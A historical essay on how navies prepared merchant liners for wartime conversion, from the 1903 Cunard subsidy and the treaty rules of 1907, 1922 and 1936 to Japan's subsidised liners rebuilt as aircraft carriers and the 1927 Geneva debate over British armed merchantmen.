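Commercial rivalry did as much as naval planning to bring about the Cunard agreement. The American banker J. Pierpont Morgan was buying up Atlantic shipping lines, and German liners had held the speed record for the crossing since 1897. This caused an outcry in Britain, according to an account from the University of Glasgow. Cunard resisted Morgan's approaches, and its chairman, Lord Inverclyde, asked the government for a loan. Hansard (1903), the record of the British Parliament, dates the outline of the deal to 30 September 1902. By then the government had also agreed with Morgan on the wartime use of his company's ships. The House of Commons approved the agreement on 12 August 1903, according to Hansard (1908).

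The terms in the table come from GG Archives' *The Story of the Cunard Line* (1902), the Gisborne Times' *Cunard Company* (1903), rmslusitania.info's *Conception and Design* and a contemporary summary in the online archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Loan | the cost of two new ships, up to £2.6 million, repayable over 20 years |
| Interest | 2.75 per cent a year |
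| Security | a first charge on the new ships and the rest of Cunard's fleet |
| Yearly payment | £150,000 for 20 years, or £75,000 per ship |
| Mail contract | a further £68,000 a year |
| Speed | at least 24.5 knots (24 to 25 in some versions) |
| Design | subject to the Admiralty's approval |
| Use by the government | Cunard's whole fleet, present and future, available for hire or purchase |
| Nationality | Cunard to stay British, with mainly British officers and crews |

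In Hansard (1913), a Treasury minister said that the £150,000 bought the right to hire the two ships, or to buy them ahead of anyone else, "as armed cruisers". Hansard (1910) shows that the money came from the navy's budget. Some later accounts, including rmslusitania.info's *Design and Construction*, instead describe it as a payment for carrying mail.

In 1906 an MP named Bellairs asked how much the yearly payment and the low-interest loan were worth to Cunard together (Hansard, 1906). Each percentage point that the loan's rate was below the market rate saved the company £26,000 in the first year. If Cunard repaid the loan in twenty equal instalments, it would pay about £3.35 million including interest and receive £3 million in yearly payments over the same period. The state would therefore cover about nine-tenths of Cunard's repayments.

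Cunard still took a large risk. According to National Museums Liverpool's *Lusitania*, the shipyards charged their actual costs plus a percentage for profit, on ships bigger than anyone had built before. It became clear that the loan would run out well before the ships were finished. Relations with the *Mauretania*'s builder became so bad that Cunard stopped its monthly payments until the contract forced it to resume. The company also had to run two very expensive ships for twenty years, whether or not passengers filled them.

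### The Hague rules of 1907

In October 1907, governments at the Hague peace conference agreed on six conditions for converting merchant ships into warships, set out in the conference's seventh convention. A converted ship had to be under the direct authority of the state whose flag it flew and carry the outward marks of that state's warships. Its commander had to hold a naval commission and appear on the navy's list of officers. The crew had to be under naval discipline and obey the laws of war. The government also had to add the ship to its published list of warships as soon as possible.

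The naval historian Michael Crawford explains that the convention was meant to reaffirm the abolition of privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to attack enemy trade. The European powers had given up privateering in the Declaration of Paris of 1856. The United States joined neither agreement.

The convention dealt with a ship's legal status after conversion. It did not limit how many ships a country could convert or what preparations the country could make beforehand. The delegates also could not agree on whether a country could convert a ship on the high seas, so they left the question open. A government could therefore send a liner out as a civilian ship and arm it later, far from any port where a rival might notice.

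### Why the fastest liners made poor cruisers

The navy had paid £75,000 a year each for the *Mauretania* and the *Lusitania*, but they were of almost no use to it as cruisers. The Admiralty took over the *Mauretania* in August 1914 but soon gave it back. It later carried troops and served as a hospital ship. The *Lusitania* stayed in Cunard's passenger service.

Coal was the main problem. Power rises steeply with speed, so a liner designed for 24.5 knots needs about three times the power of a similar one designed for 17. At full speed, each of the Cunard ships burned close to 1,000 tons of coal a day. A cruiser on patrol has to stay at sea for weeks, usually at moderate speed, and a smaller ship with smaller engines was cheaper and could go longer between visits to port. The largest liners were also easy to hit and awkward to handle because of their size. The *Aquitania*, another large Cunard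 ship, collided with a merchant ship within weeks of becoming a cruiser. White Star's *Oceanic* ran aground off the Shetland island of Foula in September 1914 and became a total loss.

The agreement also unexpectedly gave Germany an argument for sinking the *Lusitania* that it could not have made about an ordinary liner. On 7 May 1915 a German submarine sank the ship off Ireland, killing almost 1,200 people. In a note to the United States three weeks later, the German government pointed out that Britain had built the ship with public money as an auxiliary cruiser and included it in a navy list. It also claimed that the ship carried hidden guns, which the American government denied. But the subsidy did not make it lawful to attack an unarmed passenger ship without warning.

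### Armed liners in battle

Germany's experience with a fast liner was similar. The *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse*, which had taken the Atlantic speed record in 1897, left port in August 1914 as a raider with six 4.1-inch guns and sank three ships. On 26 August, little more than three weeks into the war, the elderly British cruiser *Highflyer* found it taking on coal off the coast of Spanish Sahara and put it permanently out of action.

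The most famous fight between two liners took place on 14 September 1914 near Trindade, an island far off the coast of Brazil. The German *Cap Trafalgar* had set out as a passenger ship and taken two 4.1-inch guns and some much smaller weapons from a gunboat at sea. The Hague delegates had been unable to agree on this kind of conversion. Cunard's *Carmania* carried eight 4.7-inch guns, which a British yard had fitted in about a week. The *Cap Trafalgar* sank after more than an hour and a half. The *Carmania* survived with its bridge burned out and dozens of shell holes in its hull and upper works.

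The *Carmania* was several knots slower than the two subsidised ships. The navy had not paid for it separately, but could hire it because the 1903 agreement covered Cunard's whole fleet. The right to hire ordinary liners proved more useful to the navy than the two subsidised ships.

Armed liners did their most important work on blockade. From the end of 1914 they replaced old cruisers on the patrol between Scotland, Norway and Iceland, where they stopped merchant ships and searched them for goods bound for Germany. The ships had to stay at sea in bad weather and carry enough guns to make a freighter stop. The patrol was still dangerous. In February 1916 the armed liner *Alcantara* intercepted the *Greif*, a German cargo ship with concealed guns, and both ships sank.

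The most successful German raiders were converted cargo ships. The *Möwe*, built to carry bananas, captured or sank about forty ships and laid the mines that sank the British battleship *King Edward VII*. Nobody had subsidised it for speed, and its main advantage was that it looked like an ordinary freighter.

### HMS *Argus*

One wartime conversion went much further than mounting guns and turned an unfinished liner into an aircraft carrier. In 1914 the Beardmore yard near Glasgow was building the liner *Conte Rosso* for an Italian company. Work stopped when war broke out, and the British navy bought the ship for conversion in September 1916. Beardmore launched it as the *Argus* in December 1917, and it entered service in September 1918.

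The *Argus* was the first carrier with a flat deck running unobstructed from bow to stern. The builders ducted the boiler smoke aft under the deck, so no funnel blocked landing aircraft. The ship displaced about 14,500 tons, made 20 knots and carried up to twenty aircraft. The First World War ended before it could be used in combat, but it was still used to train pilots and deliver aircraft in the Second World War.

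Converting the *Argus* took two years, far too long to exceed a treaty limit by surprise. But the original designers had made no provision for aircraft, so a liner designed with a flight deck in mind could presumably have become a carrier faster. The negotiators in Washington had the example of the *Argus*, but the rules they wrote for merchant ships dealt with guns.

### From the American proposal to Article XIV

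The American proposal of 12 November 1921, the first day of the conference, ended with a paragraph on the merchant marine. The US Senate printed the proposal in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). The Americans argued that merchant ships became more important as navies became smaller, so the powers needed rules on converting them for war. For example, arming ten liners would add a quarter to the numbers of a navy with forty cruisers, but half if a treaty had cut that navy to twenty.

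Elsewhere in the proposal, the Americans exempted existing "vessels readily convertible from merchant vessels" from the tonnage limits, along with tugs, tenders and supply ships. They chose to restrict conversion itself, evidently because they did not want to count every ship that might later be armed. They proposed no limit on naval aircraft, which they also thought easy to adapt from civil types.

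The final article bans peacetime "preparations" in merchant ships for installing "warlike armaments" to convert the ships into warships, but allows "the necessary stiffening of decks" to mount guns of up to 6 inches. A New Zealand delegate's report in the National Library of New Zealand describes the treaty as the American scheme with the changes needed to win the other powers' consent. The exception for stiffened decks may have been one of those changes. It suited Britain best, because Britain had the largest fleet of fast liners and the most experience of arming them.

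The exception also had a practical case behind it. A liner's upper decks are too light to take a gun's recoil. Strengthening them means adding plates and pillars in spaces that the owner wants for cabins, and this is easiest during construction. Once the decks are strong enough, a yard can mount the guns in days. The exception therefore allowed the slowest part of an ordinary conversion. In return, its 6-inch limit kept the guns on armed liners smaller than the 8-inch guns that the treaty allowed for cruisers.

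### What Article XIV left free

Three phrases limited what the article banned. It covered only preparations "in merchant ships", so anything a navy did on shore was allowed. The preparations had to be for "warlike armaments", so the ban did not cover speed or most features of the hull. They also had to be "for the purpose of" conversion, so an owner with a commercial reason for a feature had a defence. The table applies this reading to the main things a navy might have wanted.

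| Peacetime preparation | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthening decks for 6-inch guns | yes | the stated exception |
| Strengthening decks for 8-inch guns | no | above the ceiling |
| Building in magazines or ammunition hoists | probably not | preparation for guns, but not deck stiffening |
| High speed, or engines placed low in the hull for protection | yes | not armament |
| Loans, subsidies and contracts to hire or buy the ship | yes | no work on the ship |
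| Storing guns on shore and training crews | yes | not "in" the ship |
| Large open spaces and shafts suited to aircraft | arguable | depends on whether aircraft were "armaments" |

The American proposal would have stopped the powers from making parts for new warships, including guns, before they had authorised the ships. The negotiators could have applied a similar rule to the guns of a future armed liner, but Article XIV contains none, so a navy could keep a full set in a warehouse beside the liner's home port.

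The last row of the table mattered most for what followed. Articles IX and X limit the "armament" of aircraft carriers, and in both the word refers to guns. The scrapping rules also list guns, torpedoes and ammunition separately from landing platforms and "aviation accessories". By that usage, a hold designed to become a hangar was not a preparation for armament. A critic could reply that an aircraft carrying bombs is plainly a weapon, and that the ban's phrase, "warlike armaments", is broader than "armament". The question was unsettled enough that a government could build a ship with such a hold and defend the decision.

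The ban clearly did not cover subsidies, so an existing one could continue. Cunard's mail contract under the 1903 arrangement was due to run until 15 November 1927, more than four years after the treaty came into force.

Article XI limited what a navy could do with a prepared liner before a war. It exempted some ships from the 10,000-ton limit, but not those that a government had taken over in peacetime "for fighting purposes". A power therefore could not commission the *Mauretania* as a cruiser in peacetime and leave it out of the count. The treaty defined an armed ship of that size as a capital ship unless it was a carrier. Once at war, a power could suspend this limit by notifying the others.

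### How a breach might have come to light

A liner was in some ways easier to monitor than a warship. It called regularly at foreign ports, passengers walked its decks, and foreign yards sometimes repaired it. Insurers relied on surveyors who examined its plans and structure. A magazine or an ammunition hoist would have been hard to explain to all these people.

The exception for 6-inch guns made an inspector's job harder, because an observer who found extra plating under a liner's deck had to work out what size of gun it could support. Without the exception, any deck strengthened for guns would have been evidence of a breach. An 8-inch shell weighed about two and a half times as much as a 6-inch one, so the difference in structure was considerable, but a visitor could not judge it from above the planking, and the treaty gave nobody the right to see the plans.

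American officers complained publicly about British liners in 1927, when a second naval conference failed partly over cruisers and 6-inch guns. Time reported that they worried liners such as the *Mauretania* could become light fighting ships "by the mere mounting of guns". Article XIV allowed liners that needed only their guns, so the officers were not alleging a breach of the treaty.

Such a ship was also becoming less useful as a cruiser. In October 1934 an article in the *Marine Review* (reproduced by Maritime History of the Great Lakes) argued that the treaties had widened the gap between warships and merchant ships, because limits on size and guns had led warship designers to concentrate on quality. The new American liner *Washington* made 20 knots, while cruisers could exceed 30 and had armour and modern fire control. The gap mattered less for a carrier, because its aircraft did most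 of the fighting at a distance. A liner with a flight deck could launch the same types of aircraft as a purpose-built carrier if it was fast enough.

### The rule of 1936

Article 9 of the 1936 London treaty, in the text on NavWeaps, kept the old wording of the rule on merchant ships but raised the limit on gun calibre from 6 to 6.1 inches. The new limit matched the calibre that separated light from heavy cruisers in the 1930 treaty. The negotiators rewrote the definition of an aircraft carrier to cover ships "adapted" for aircraft, but did not add aircraft to the rule on merchant ships.

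The treaty's new duty to give notice of a conversion covered ships built "by or for" one of the governments, so it may not have applied to privately owned liners. If it didn't, a shipping company could have prepared a liner for a flight deck without anyone having to report it, as long as the work did not turn the liner into a warship.

The rule bound only the parties to the 1936 treaty, which Japan never joined. From January 1937 a Japanese yard could legally prepare a liner for guns of any size, and no one could still argue that providing space for aircraft broke a treaty.

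## Japan's subsidised liners of the 1930s

During the Second World War Japan converted seven passenger liners into aircraft carriers. Six were Japanese and built with government subsidies, and the seventh was a German liner stranded in Kobe. Japan began building the six subsidised ships after the treaty limits had lapsed, so Article XIV, the 1922 rule against preparing merchant ships for weapons, did not apply to them. The rule had covered an earlier group of subsidised freighters and tankers, some of which had positions for guns.

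### Bounties for fast freighters

In 1932 the Japanese government offered shipowners a bounty for replacing old ships with fewer, faster ones. Under the first plan, owners had to scrap 400,000 gross tons and build 200,000. Gross tonnage measures the enclosed space in a merchant ship, at 100 cubic feet to the ton, so it can't be compared with a warship's displacement. The bounty was at most ¥54 a ton, roughly a fifth of the ¥250 or so a ton that a fast cargo ship then cost to build. By 1936 this plan and two smaller ones had led to 48 new ships totalling about 300,000 tons.

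In late 1934 the American vice consul in Kobe, McClintock, learned that the Japanese navy had been adding to the bounty. According to *Report by the Vice Consul at Kobe (McClintock)*, the navy paid most of the owners another ¥5 a ton for "special provisions", which covered speed, range, deep tanks and gun positions. This was about ¥35,000 for a 7,000-ton ship, or 2 per cent of its cost. McClintock estimated the total at ¥705,050, which implies that owners accepted the navy's terms for about 141,000 tons of shipping.

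Two companies apparently refused. McClintock's informant, a Kobe shipowner, thought the payment was too small to cover the extra work, but a surveyor for Lloyd's said it was more than enough for gun positions. McClintock believed that one of the companies, Mitsui Bussan Kaisha, wanted to avoid obligations to the navy. The refusal made little difference to the ships' military value, because Mitsui's new freighters could make more than 18 knots, had ample tanks, and lacked only the gun positions.

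The navy, the big dockyards and the shipowners wanted a much larger programme of 500,000 tons over five years. The finance ministry rejected it in 1934 because it could not find the money. Instead, it budgeted for a bounty of ¥30 a ton on 50,000 tons in the following year. Building costs had by then risen to about ¥350 a ton, so the bounty covered less than a tenth of the cost. McClintock expected the two largest shipping lines, Nippon Yusen Kaisha (NYK) and Osaka Shosen Kaisha, to build fast liners anyway because they needed new ships.

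### The subsidies of 1937 and 1938

Japan was planning its next shipping subsidies before the treaty limits ended. *Japanese Shipping* (Dominion, July 1936), a New Zealand newspaper report, described a government plan that included 20-knot freighters "for defence and commercial purposes". By February 1937, when the limits had lapsed, the government was introducing a bill to subsidise new ships for foreign routes, according to *Japan's Foreign Ships* (Hawke's Bay Herald-Tribune, 1937).

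A subsidy for "superior ships" followed that year. History of War's *Taiyo Class aircraft carriers* dates the funding of three NYK liners to 1937 and says their designers made them easy to convert into carriers. The ships were the *Nitta Maru*, *Yawata Maru* and *Kasuga Maru*, whose initials spell NYK.

In 1938 the government added a scheme for larger ships. NYK ordered two, the *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru*, late that year. The navy ministry paid 60 per cent of the building cost, almost three times the share the 1932 bounty had covered, and in return NYK accepted a design that would let a yard convert the ships into aircraft carriers.

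The company also had commercial reasons to expand. A newspaper report of June 1938, *Ships for Japan*, linked the country's building boom partly to the passengers expected for the 1940 Olympic Games in Tokyo. But Japan gave up the Games in July 1938, before NYK ordered the two large liners, so the company had less reason to build such expensive ships with its own money.

### A liner designed around a hangar

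The *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru* had a double hull, a strengthened main deck, extra fuel capacity and a bulkhead between the turbine rooms. The designers left more height between decks and more room for electric cables, and arranged the cabins and superstructure so that a yard could later fit hangars and aircraft lifts. The stronger hull and better compartments would have benefited passengers too, but the designers also provided space for aviation fuel, which a liner had no use for.

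NYK wanted a top speed of 24 knots, to save fuel, while the navy wanted at least 25.5. They agreed to install the more powerful engines but limit them to 80 per cent of full power in peacetime. Because the power a ship needs rises much faster than its speed, 80 per cent of the power gives about 93 per cent of the speed, or 23.7 knots. NYK therefore got nearly the speed it wanted, and the navy could gain about two more knots by lifting the limit.

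Weapons and Warfare calls it strange that the designers made no provision for gun foundations or for routing boiler smoke to one side of a flight deck. The yards dealt with the smoke by building a large funnel into the bridge on the starboard side and tilting it 26 degrees outward. MacDonald describes the same arrangement on the purpose-built *Taihō*.

### Eight months or fifteen?

Weapons and Warfare gives two incompatible dates for the start of the conversion. It says in one passage that the navy took over both liners in October 1941 and commissioned them within eight months, but in another that conversion began in late 1940.

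The navy ministry bought the *Kashiwara Maru* and the *Izumo Maru* on 10 February 1941, while both were still on the slip, and gave them numbers in place of names to keep the conversion secret. They were launched that June. The October date is therefore too late. It may belong to a different liner, the *Yawata Maru*, which the navy took over in October 1941. The October date also cannot support the claim for both ships. The *Kashiwara Maru* entered service as the *Junyō* on 3 May 1942, about seven months after the beginning of October, but the *Izumo Maru* did not enter service as the *Hiyō* until 31 July, about ten months after it.

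Converting the *Junyō* took almost 15 months from the purchase, and converting the *Hiyō* took almost 18. If work on the carrier design began in late 1940, before the sale, the conversions took a few months longer. Both ships had been built only up to the main deck, so the yards did not have to tear out finished cabins and upper decks.

The conversion was also expensive, even though the ships had been designed for it. The navy paid ¥48.3 million for the two ships and budgeted ¥38.1 million to convert them, almost four-fifths of the purchase price, plus ¥27.8 million for weapons and aircraft.

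The *Junyō* took more than three years from keel laying to commissioning, and the *Hiyō* took 32 months, the same as the *Taihō*. Japan gained time because NYK's order had put two large hulls on the slips before the navy needed them, not because liners were faster to build.

### The *Junyō* and *Hiyō* in service

Each ship displaced about 24,000 tons and carried 53 aircraft in two stacked hangars. They were nearly 9 knots slower than the *Shōkaku*, a purpose-built carrier of similar displacement. They also had little armour. Two one-inch steel plates protected the sides of the engine and boiler rooms, and a single layer protected the magazines and aviation fuel. When the *Junyō* entered service, its aircrew used the original wood-panelled passenger cabins. The navy removed the cabins in the summer of 1944 and filled the spaces around the fuel tanks with concrete.

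The *Junyō* first saw action off the Aleutian Islands in June 1942, while Japan was losing four carriers at Midway. The navy had classed it as an auxiliary carrier, but reclassified it as a regular one in July. In October its aircraft fought at the Battle of the Santa Cruz Islands. One of them torpedoed the American carrier *Hornet*, which was already badly damaged, and the Americans gave up trying to save the ship. Engine trouble kept the *Hiyō* out of that battle. American aircraft hit it with a torpedo in June 1944, and it sank after fuel vapour exploded.

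Weapons and Warfare judges that these two were the only ships to fulfil the promise of Japan's convertible ship programme. They were well timed, because no other new carriers above 20,000 tons joined the Japanese fleet between October 1941 and February 1944.

### The smaller liners

The other conversions were simpler. According to Weapons and Warfare, the yard at Sasebo converted the *Kasuga Maru*, later the *Taiyō*, by clearing the hull down to the upper deck, building a 300-foot hangar and laying a 492-foot flight deck over it. The yard also fitted two lifts and routed the boiler smoke out to starboard. The navy had taken over the unfinished ship on 1 May 1941 and commissioned it four months later.

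The *Yawata Maru* and *Nitta Maru* had already entered service as liners. Their conversions at Kure took about six months and five months respectively, based on dates from the ship-history site Warshipsresearch (*Japanese passenger ship Yawata Maru 1938-1941 and escort carrier Unyo 1942-1944*, 2026; *Japanese passenger ship Nitta Maru 1938-1942 and escort carrier Chuyo 1942-1943*, 2026). Osaka Shosen Kaisha's *Argentina Maru* became the *Kaiyō*, but its sister, the *Brazil Maru*, sank while serving as a troopship before conversion could begin.

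The seventh liner was the German *Scharnhorst*, which Japan had not subsidised. It had been in Kobe since war broke out in Europe in 1939. According to Tully's *IJN Shinyo* (2002), the Japanese government bought it in the spring of 1942 as a possible troop transport, but after Midway chose to make it a training carrier, the *Shinyō*. Its hull was similar to the *Nitta Maru*'s, so the yard at Kure adapted the plans from that ship's conversion.

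In the table, the times for the *Junyō* and *Hiyō* start when the navy bought them, and the time for the *Shinyō* starts when it arrived in dry dock. The time for the *Shōkaku* covers its whole construction.

| Carrier | Former ship | Work began | Completed | Months | Speed (knots) | Aircraft | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Junyō* | *Kashiwara Maru* | February 1941 | May 1942 | 15 | 25.5 | 53 | Survived the war, scrapped |
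| *Hiyō* | *Izumo Maru* | February 1941 | July 1942 | 18 | 25.5 | 53 | Sunk by aircraft, June 1944 |
| *Taiyō* | *Kasuga Maru* | May 1941 | September 1941 | 4 | 21 | 27 | Sunk by a submarine, August 1944 |
| *Unyō* | *Yawata Maru* | November 1941 | May 1942 | 6 | 21 | 30 | Sunk by a submarine, September 1944 |
| *Chūyō* | *Nitta Maru* | July 1942 | November 1942 | 5 | 21 | 30 | Sunk by a submarine, December 1943 |
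| *Kaiyō* | *Argentina Maru* | December 1942 | November 1943 | 11 | 24 | 24 | Disabled by a mine and air attack, July 1945 |
| *Shinyō* | *Scharnhorst* | September 1942 | December 1943 | 15 | 22 | 33 | Sunk by a submarine, November 1944 |
| *Shōkaku* | none | December 1937 | August 1941 | 44 | 34 | 72 | Sunk by a submarine, June 1944 |

The subsidised designs probably cut months from conversion, though the dates do not show how many. The *Shinyō* took about three times as long to convert as the *Chūyō*, a subsidised liner with a similar hull that went through the same yard. Some of the difference may come from wartime shortages and competing work in 1943, when the *Kaiyō* also took much longer than the earlier ships.

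Conversion took four to six months, fast enough to surprise a rival, but the ships were disappointing. History of War says the navy had hoped to use the *Taiyō* and its sisters with the main fleet but found them too slow. Only the *Taiyō* saw front-line service, alongside the battleship *Yamato* off Guadalcanal in August 1942. The ships spent most of their time ferrying aircraft, supplies and passengers. The *Chūyō* made 13 such voyages in its first year, and American submarines torpedoed it three times before it sank, with the loss of 1,250 lives.

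These carriers might have been more useful for protecting convoys from submarines, but the navy was slow to use them this way. It had no coherent policy for anti-submarine forces until late in the war. According to Weapons and Warfare's *Japanese aircraft carrier Kaiyō*, the commanders of the First Fleet, when asked to escort a convoy, refused to let it restrict their movements. The navy moved the *Taiyō* and *Unyō* to a new escort command in December 1943, and submarines sank both within nine months.

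### A breach or a lawful hedge?

The records show a lawful hedge and no clear breach of the treaties. The *Nitta Maru*, the first of NYK's five liners to be laid down, was begun on 9 May 1938, more than 16 months after the treaty limits lapsed. The *Argentina Maru* also dates from 1938. By then no treaty limited what Japan could put in a liner. Weapons and Warfare is therefore wrong to describe the *Kashiwara Maru* and *Izumo Maru* as a way around tonnage limits, which no longer existed when NYK ordered them. The planning in 1936 was not a breach, because Article XIV did not cover budgets or designs.

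The freighters and tankers of the early 1930s are less straightforward, because Article XIV did bind Japan when yards built them. McClintock had been aboard some of NYK's new freighters and saw two gun positions on each, near the front of the central superstructure. He was also sure that three fast tankers, whose owners had close ties to the navy, had strengthened decks and gun positions. He wrote that several NYK liners, including the 17,000-ton *Asama Maru*, had them too. The treaty allowed strengthened decks but not permanent gun mountings. McClintock used "placements" and "mountings" interchangeably, so his report does not show whether Japan broke the treaty.

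He did not treat the matter as a scandal, noting that ships built with American subsidies under a 1928 law also had gun positions and that nobody had found this surprising. If the Japanese ships broke the rule, American ones may well have broken it too.

Weapons and Warfare counts the *Asama Maru* and its two sisters as the first of the convertible carriers, but McClintock mentions only guns. None of the three became a carrier, because all were lost as naval transports, so their wartime careers do not show whether they were convertible.

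### What American intelligence knew

Gun positions were easy to check in peacetime. In November 1934 a newspaper quoted an American admiral as saying that the Mitsui freighter *Azumasan Maru* had gun mountings. McClintock doubted it because he had inspected an identical sister ship and found none. All the new freighters traded with the United States, and he pointed out that any dock foreman in an American port could see whether a ship had mountings.

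The US Navy also hoped that the movements of Japanese merchant ships would give warning of war, since Japan might call them home before attacking. In April 1934 it asked for consuls around the world to compare these movements with the ships' published timetables. Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Secretary of the Navy (Swanson)*, was reluctant to order this because the effort would become public and damage relations with Japan. He told the consul in Kobe to watch more closely and left the rest to naval attachés.

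By August 1943 American intelligence knew that Japan was converting liners and could name most of them. The Division of Naval Intelligence's *CV-CVE Escort Aircraft Carriers* (1943), a recognition sheet, correctly identifies the former *Izumo Maru* and *Kashiwara Maru*. It calls the new carriers *Hitaka* and *Hayataka*, other readings of the Japanese characters for *Hiyō* and *Junyō*, so the analysts had probably seen the names in writing. The division's companion sheet, *CVE Escort Aircraft Carrier* (1943), covers the smaller liners.

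The next table compares the sheets' figures with those of the finished ships.

| Ships | Estimated speed (knots) | Actual speed (knots) | Estimated aircraft | Actual aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hiyō* and *Junyō* | 28 | 25.5 | 48–60 | 53 |
| *Taiyō*, *Unyō* and *Chūyō* | 23 | 21 | 48 | 27–30 |
| *Kaiyō* | 21 | 24 | 30 | 24 |
| *Zuihō*, a converted depot ship | 25 (?) | 28 | 36 | 30 |

The lengths were much more accurate. The sheets give 720 feet for the *Hiyō* class and 591 for the *Taiyō* class, both correct to within a foot. They mark the second figure as dating from before conversion, when the ships were ordinary liners and their dimensions were easy to find. Tonnage was harder to estimate. The sheets list the *Taiyō* class at 22,500 tons, also before conversion, while History of War gives the finished carriers a standard displacement of 17,830. The analysts put a question mark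 beside their figure of 15,000 tons for the *Zuihō*.

They did no better with carriers that had never been merchant ships. The sheet lists the *Shōkaku* at 20,000 tons, more than 5,000 below its true standard displacement, though its figure of 72 aircraft was right. Wartime secrecy was clearly a large part of the problem for both kinds of ship.

The sheets were also unreliable about which conversions were finished. They list all three ships of the *Taiyō* class as completed in 1941, but only the *Taiyō* was finished that year. They list the *Argentina Maru* as converted in 1942, but the yard had barely started by the end of that year and the ship was still not ready when the sheet appeared.

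The Division of Naval Intelligence's overview sheet *Japanese Aircraft Carriers* (1943) labels its silhouettes of the converted liners as provisional. It also notes reports of other conversions, from tenders, passenger ships, cargo ships and oilers, but states that the analysts did not know what these ships looked like. It still shows the *Chitose* and *Chiyoda* as seaplane carriers, although both had been in the dockyard for seven months and were being fitted with flight decks.

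## Merchant shipyards and fleets as a reserve of naval strength

Japan chose a handful of liners in advance for conversion, but Britain and the United States had a much larger reserve in their ordinary merchant fleets and shipyards. No treaty limited the size of either. In 1927 American officials argued that British liners were potential cruisers. Between 1941 and 1944 the United States made about a hundred small aircraft carriers from merchant hulls and designs. Almost none of this strength was available while the treaty limits were in force.

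### What a merchant yard could and could not build

A yard that built freighters had slips, cranes, plate shops and workers who could shape and join steel. It could also get boilers and engines, so it could build transports, tankers and small escorts with little new equipment. It could not make thick armour, heavy guns, gun mountings or fire-control instruments, which came from a few specialised firms. Warships also needed far more power for their size. A standard American cargo ship of about 1940 had 8,500 horsepower, while a much smaller wartime destroyer had 60,000.

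Some private yards built both merchant ships and warships and had a direct interest in naval treaties. Fanning's *Peace and Disarmament* (1994) describes how three American shipbuilders, Bethlehem, New York Shipbuilding and Newport News, paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to attend the Geneva naval conference of 1927. The firms had calculated that limits on cruisers might cost them as much as $54 million. Shearer gave reporters anti-British material, but Fanning finds that he had little effect on the negotiations.

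The table gives rounded figures in gross tons. The American fleet figures leave out ships on the Great Lakes.

| | Britain | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant fleet, 1921 | 19 million | 12 million | 3 million |
| Merchant fleet, 1939 | 18 million | 9 million | 5.6 million |
| Launched in 1919 | 1.6 million | 4.1 million | 0.6 million |
| Launched in 1933 | 133,000 | 11,000 | 74,000 |
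| Launched in 1938 | 1 million | 200,000 | 440,000 |

The American figure for 1919 came from an emergency programme that the government began in 1917. According to the Maritime Administration, the programme produced 2,312 ships by its end in 1922, but it had not reached peak output when the war stopped in November 1918. The country had been at war for 19 months by then, so most of this reserve arrived too late to be used in the war.

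The depression then shrank shipbuilding in the United States and Britain, which no treaty had attempted to do. In 1933 American yards launched merchant tonnage equal to no more than two or three ordinary freighters. British shipbuilders formed a company in 1930 to buy and close surplus yards, including Palmers at Jarrow, which had built the battleship *Resolution*. Japan's merchant fleet, by contrast, grew from a quarter of the size of the American one in 1921 to more than 60 per cent in 1939, and by 1938 Japan was launching twice as much merchant tonnage as the United States. The treaties that fixed the ratio between the two countries' navies set none for their merchant fleets or shipyards.

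Limiting the yards themselves would have been very difficult. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a study of how technology affects arms control, describes the Allied inspectors sent to Germany after 1919, who were supposed to separate machines for making weapons from general machinery. The country had some 7,000 factories, many of which could produce both military and commercial goods. The firm Rheinmetall made artillery under cover of railway work. A shipyard would have posed the same problem, because an empty slip can take a freighter or a destroyer.

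Vaynman and Volpe leave means of production out of their main set of cases. In a quick coding of the excluded technologies, they rate both industrial manufacturing and high-performance computers as hard to sort into civil and military uses and widely used across the economy. They warn against blaming the lack of treaties on these features alone, since governments also had little to gain from restraining each other's factories. The naval powers were in the same position. Britain could not have cut its shipbuilding industry to reassure the United States without damaging its own trade.

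### British liners at the Geneva conference

The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva on 20 June 1927 to limit the cruisers, destroyers and submarines that the Washington treaty had left uncapped. The Americans proposed that they and Britain each have 250,000 to 300,000 tons of cruisers, and wanted to keep the right to build 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns. Britain wanted to restrict the number of such ships and limit later cruisers to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns. It also wanted seventy cruisers, fifty-five of them light.

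American critics objected that small cruisers carried less fuel and so suited a country with naval bases all over the world. They also pointed to Britain's liners. The Evening Post's *The Other Side* (1927), a New Zealand newspaper report, says Britain had 42 merchant ships that could make 20 knots or more, while the United States had four. Britain had about 300 that could make 15 to 19 knots, and the United States had 50. According to an American newspaper quoted in the report, some of these ships could beat a light cruiser if armed with 6-inch guns.

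*From 1 June to 1 July* (1927), a news summary in the US Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings*, also counted 42 fast British ships. It claimed that naval architects on both sides agreed these ships could take 6-inch guns but not 8-inch ones. If every cruiser had 6-inch guns, an armed liner's guns would be as large as any cruiser's.

Proceedings overstated the argument when it said that a 6-inch limit would "let in the entire British merchant marine", since most merchant ships were far too slow to catch or escape a cruiser. It also applied the figure of 42 to a British proposal to reduce the guns on aircraft carriers, which made little sense because no rule required carriers to have 8-inch guns.

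A *New York Times* correspondent in Geneva had voiced this suspicion in early June, before the talks began, describing the British preference for 6-inch guns as a trick to protect armed merchantmen. The point also supported a wider American argument that equal navies would not give the two countries equal strength at sea, since Britain had more bases and a much larger merchant fleet.

Lord Jellicoe, who had commanded the British battle fleet in the First World War and was a delegate at Geneva, dismissed an armed merchant fleet as "a landsman's idea". According to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Naval Conference* (1927), he argued that the guns would be in awkward places, reservists would man the ship, and its high sides and exposed machinery would make it an easy target. He claimed that a proper cruiser could take on an unlimited number of such ships. Graham Bower (1928) added in a letter to the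 *Spectator* that conversion would waste a good merchant ship to make a bad cruiser. He said Britain's real motive was to save money, because a cruiser with 8-inch guns cost about £2 million and one with 6-inch guns less than half as much.

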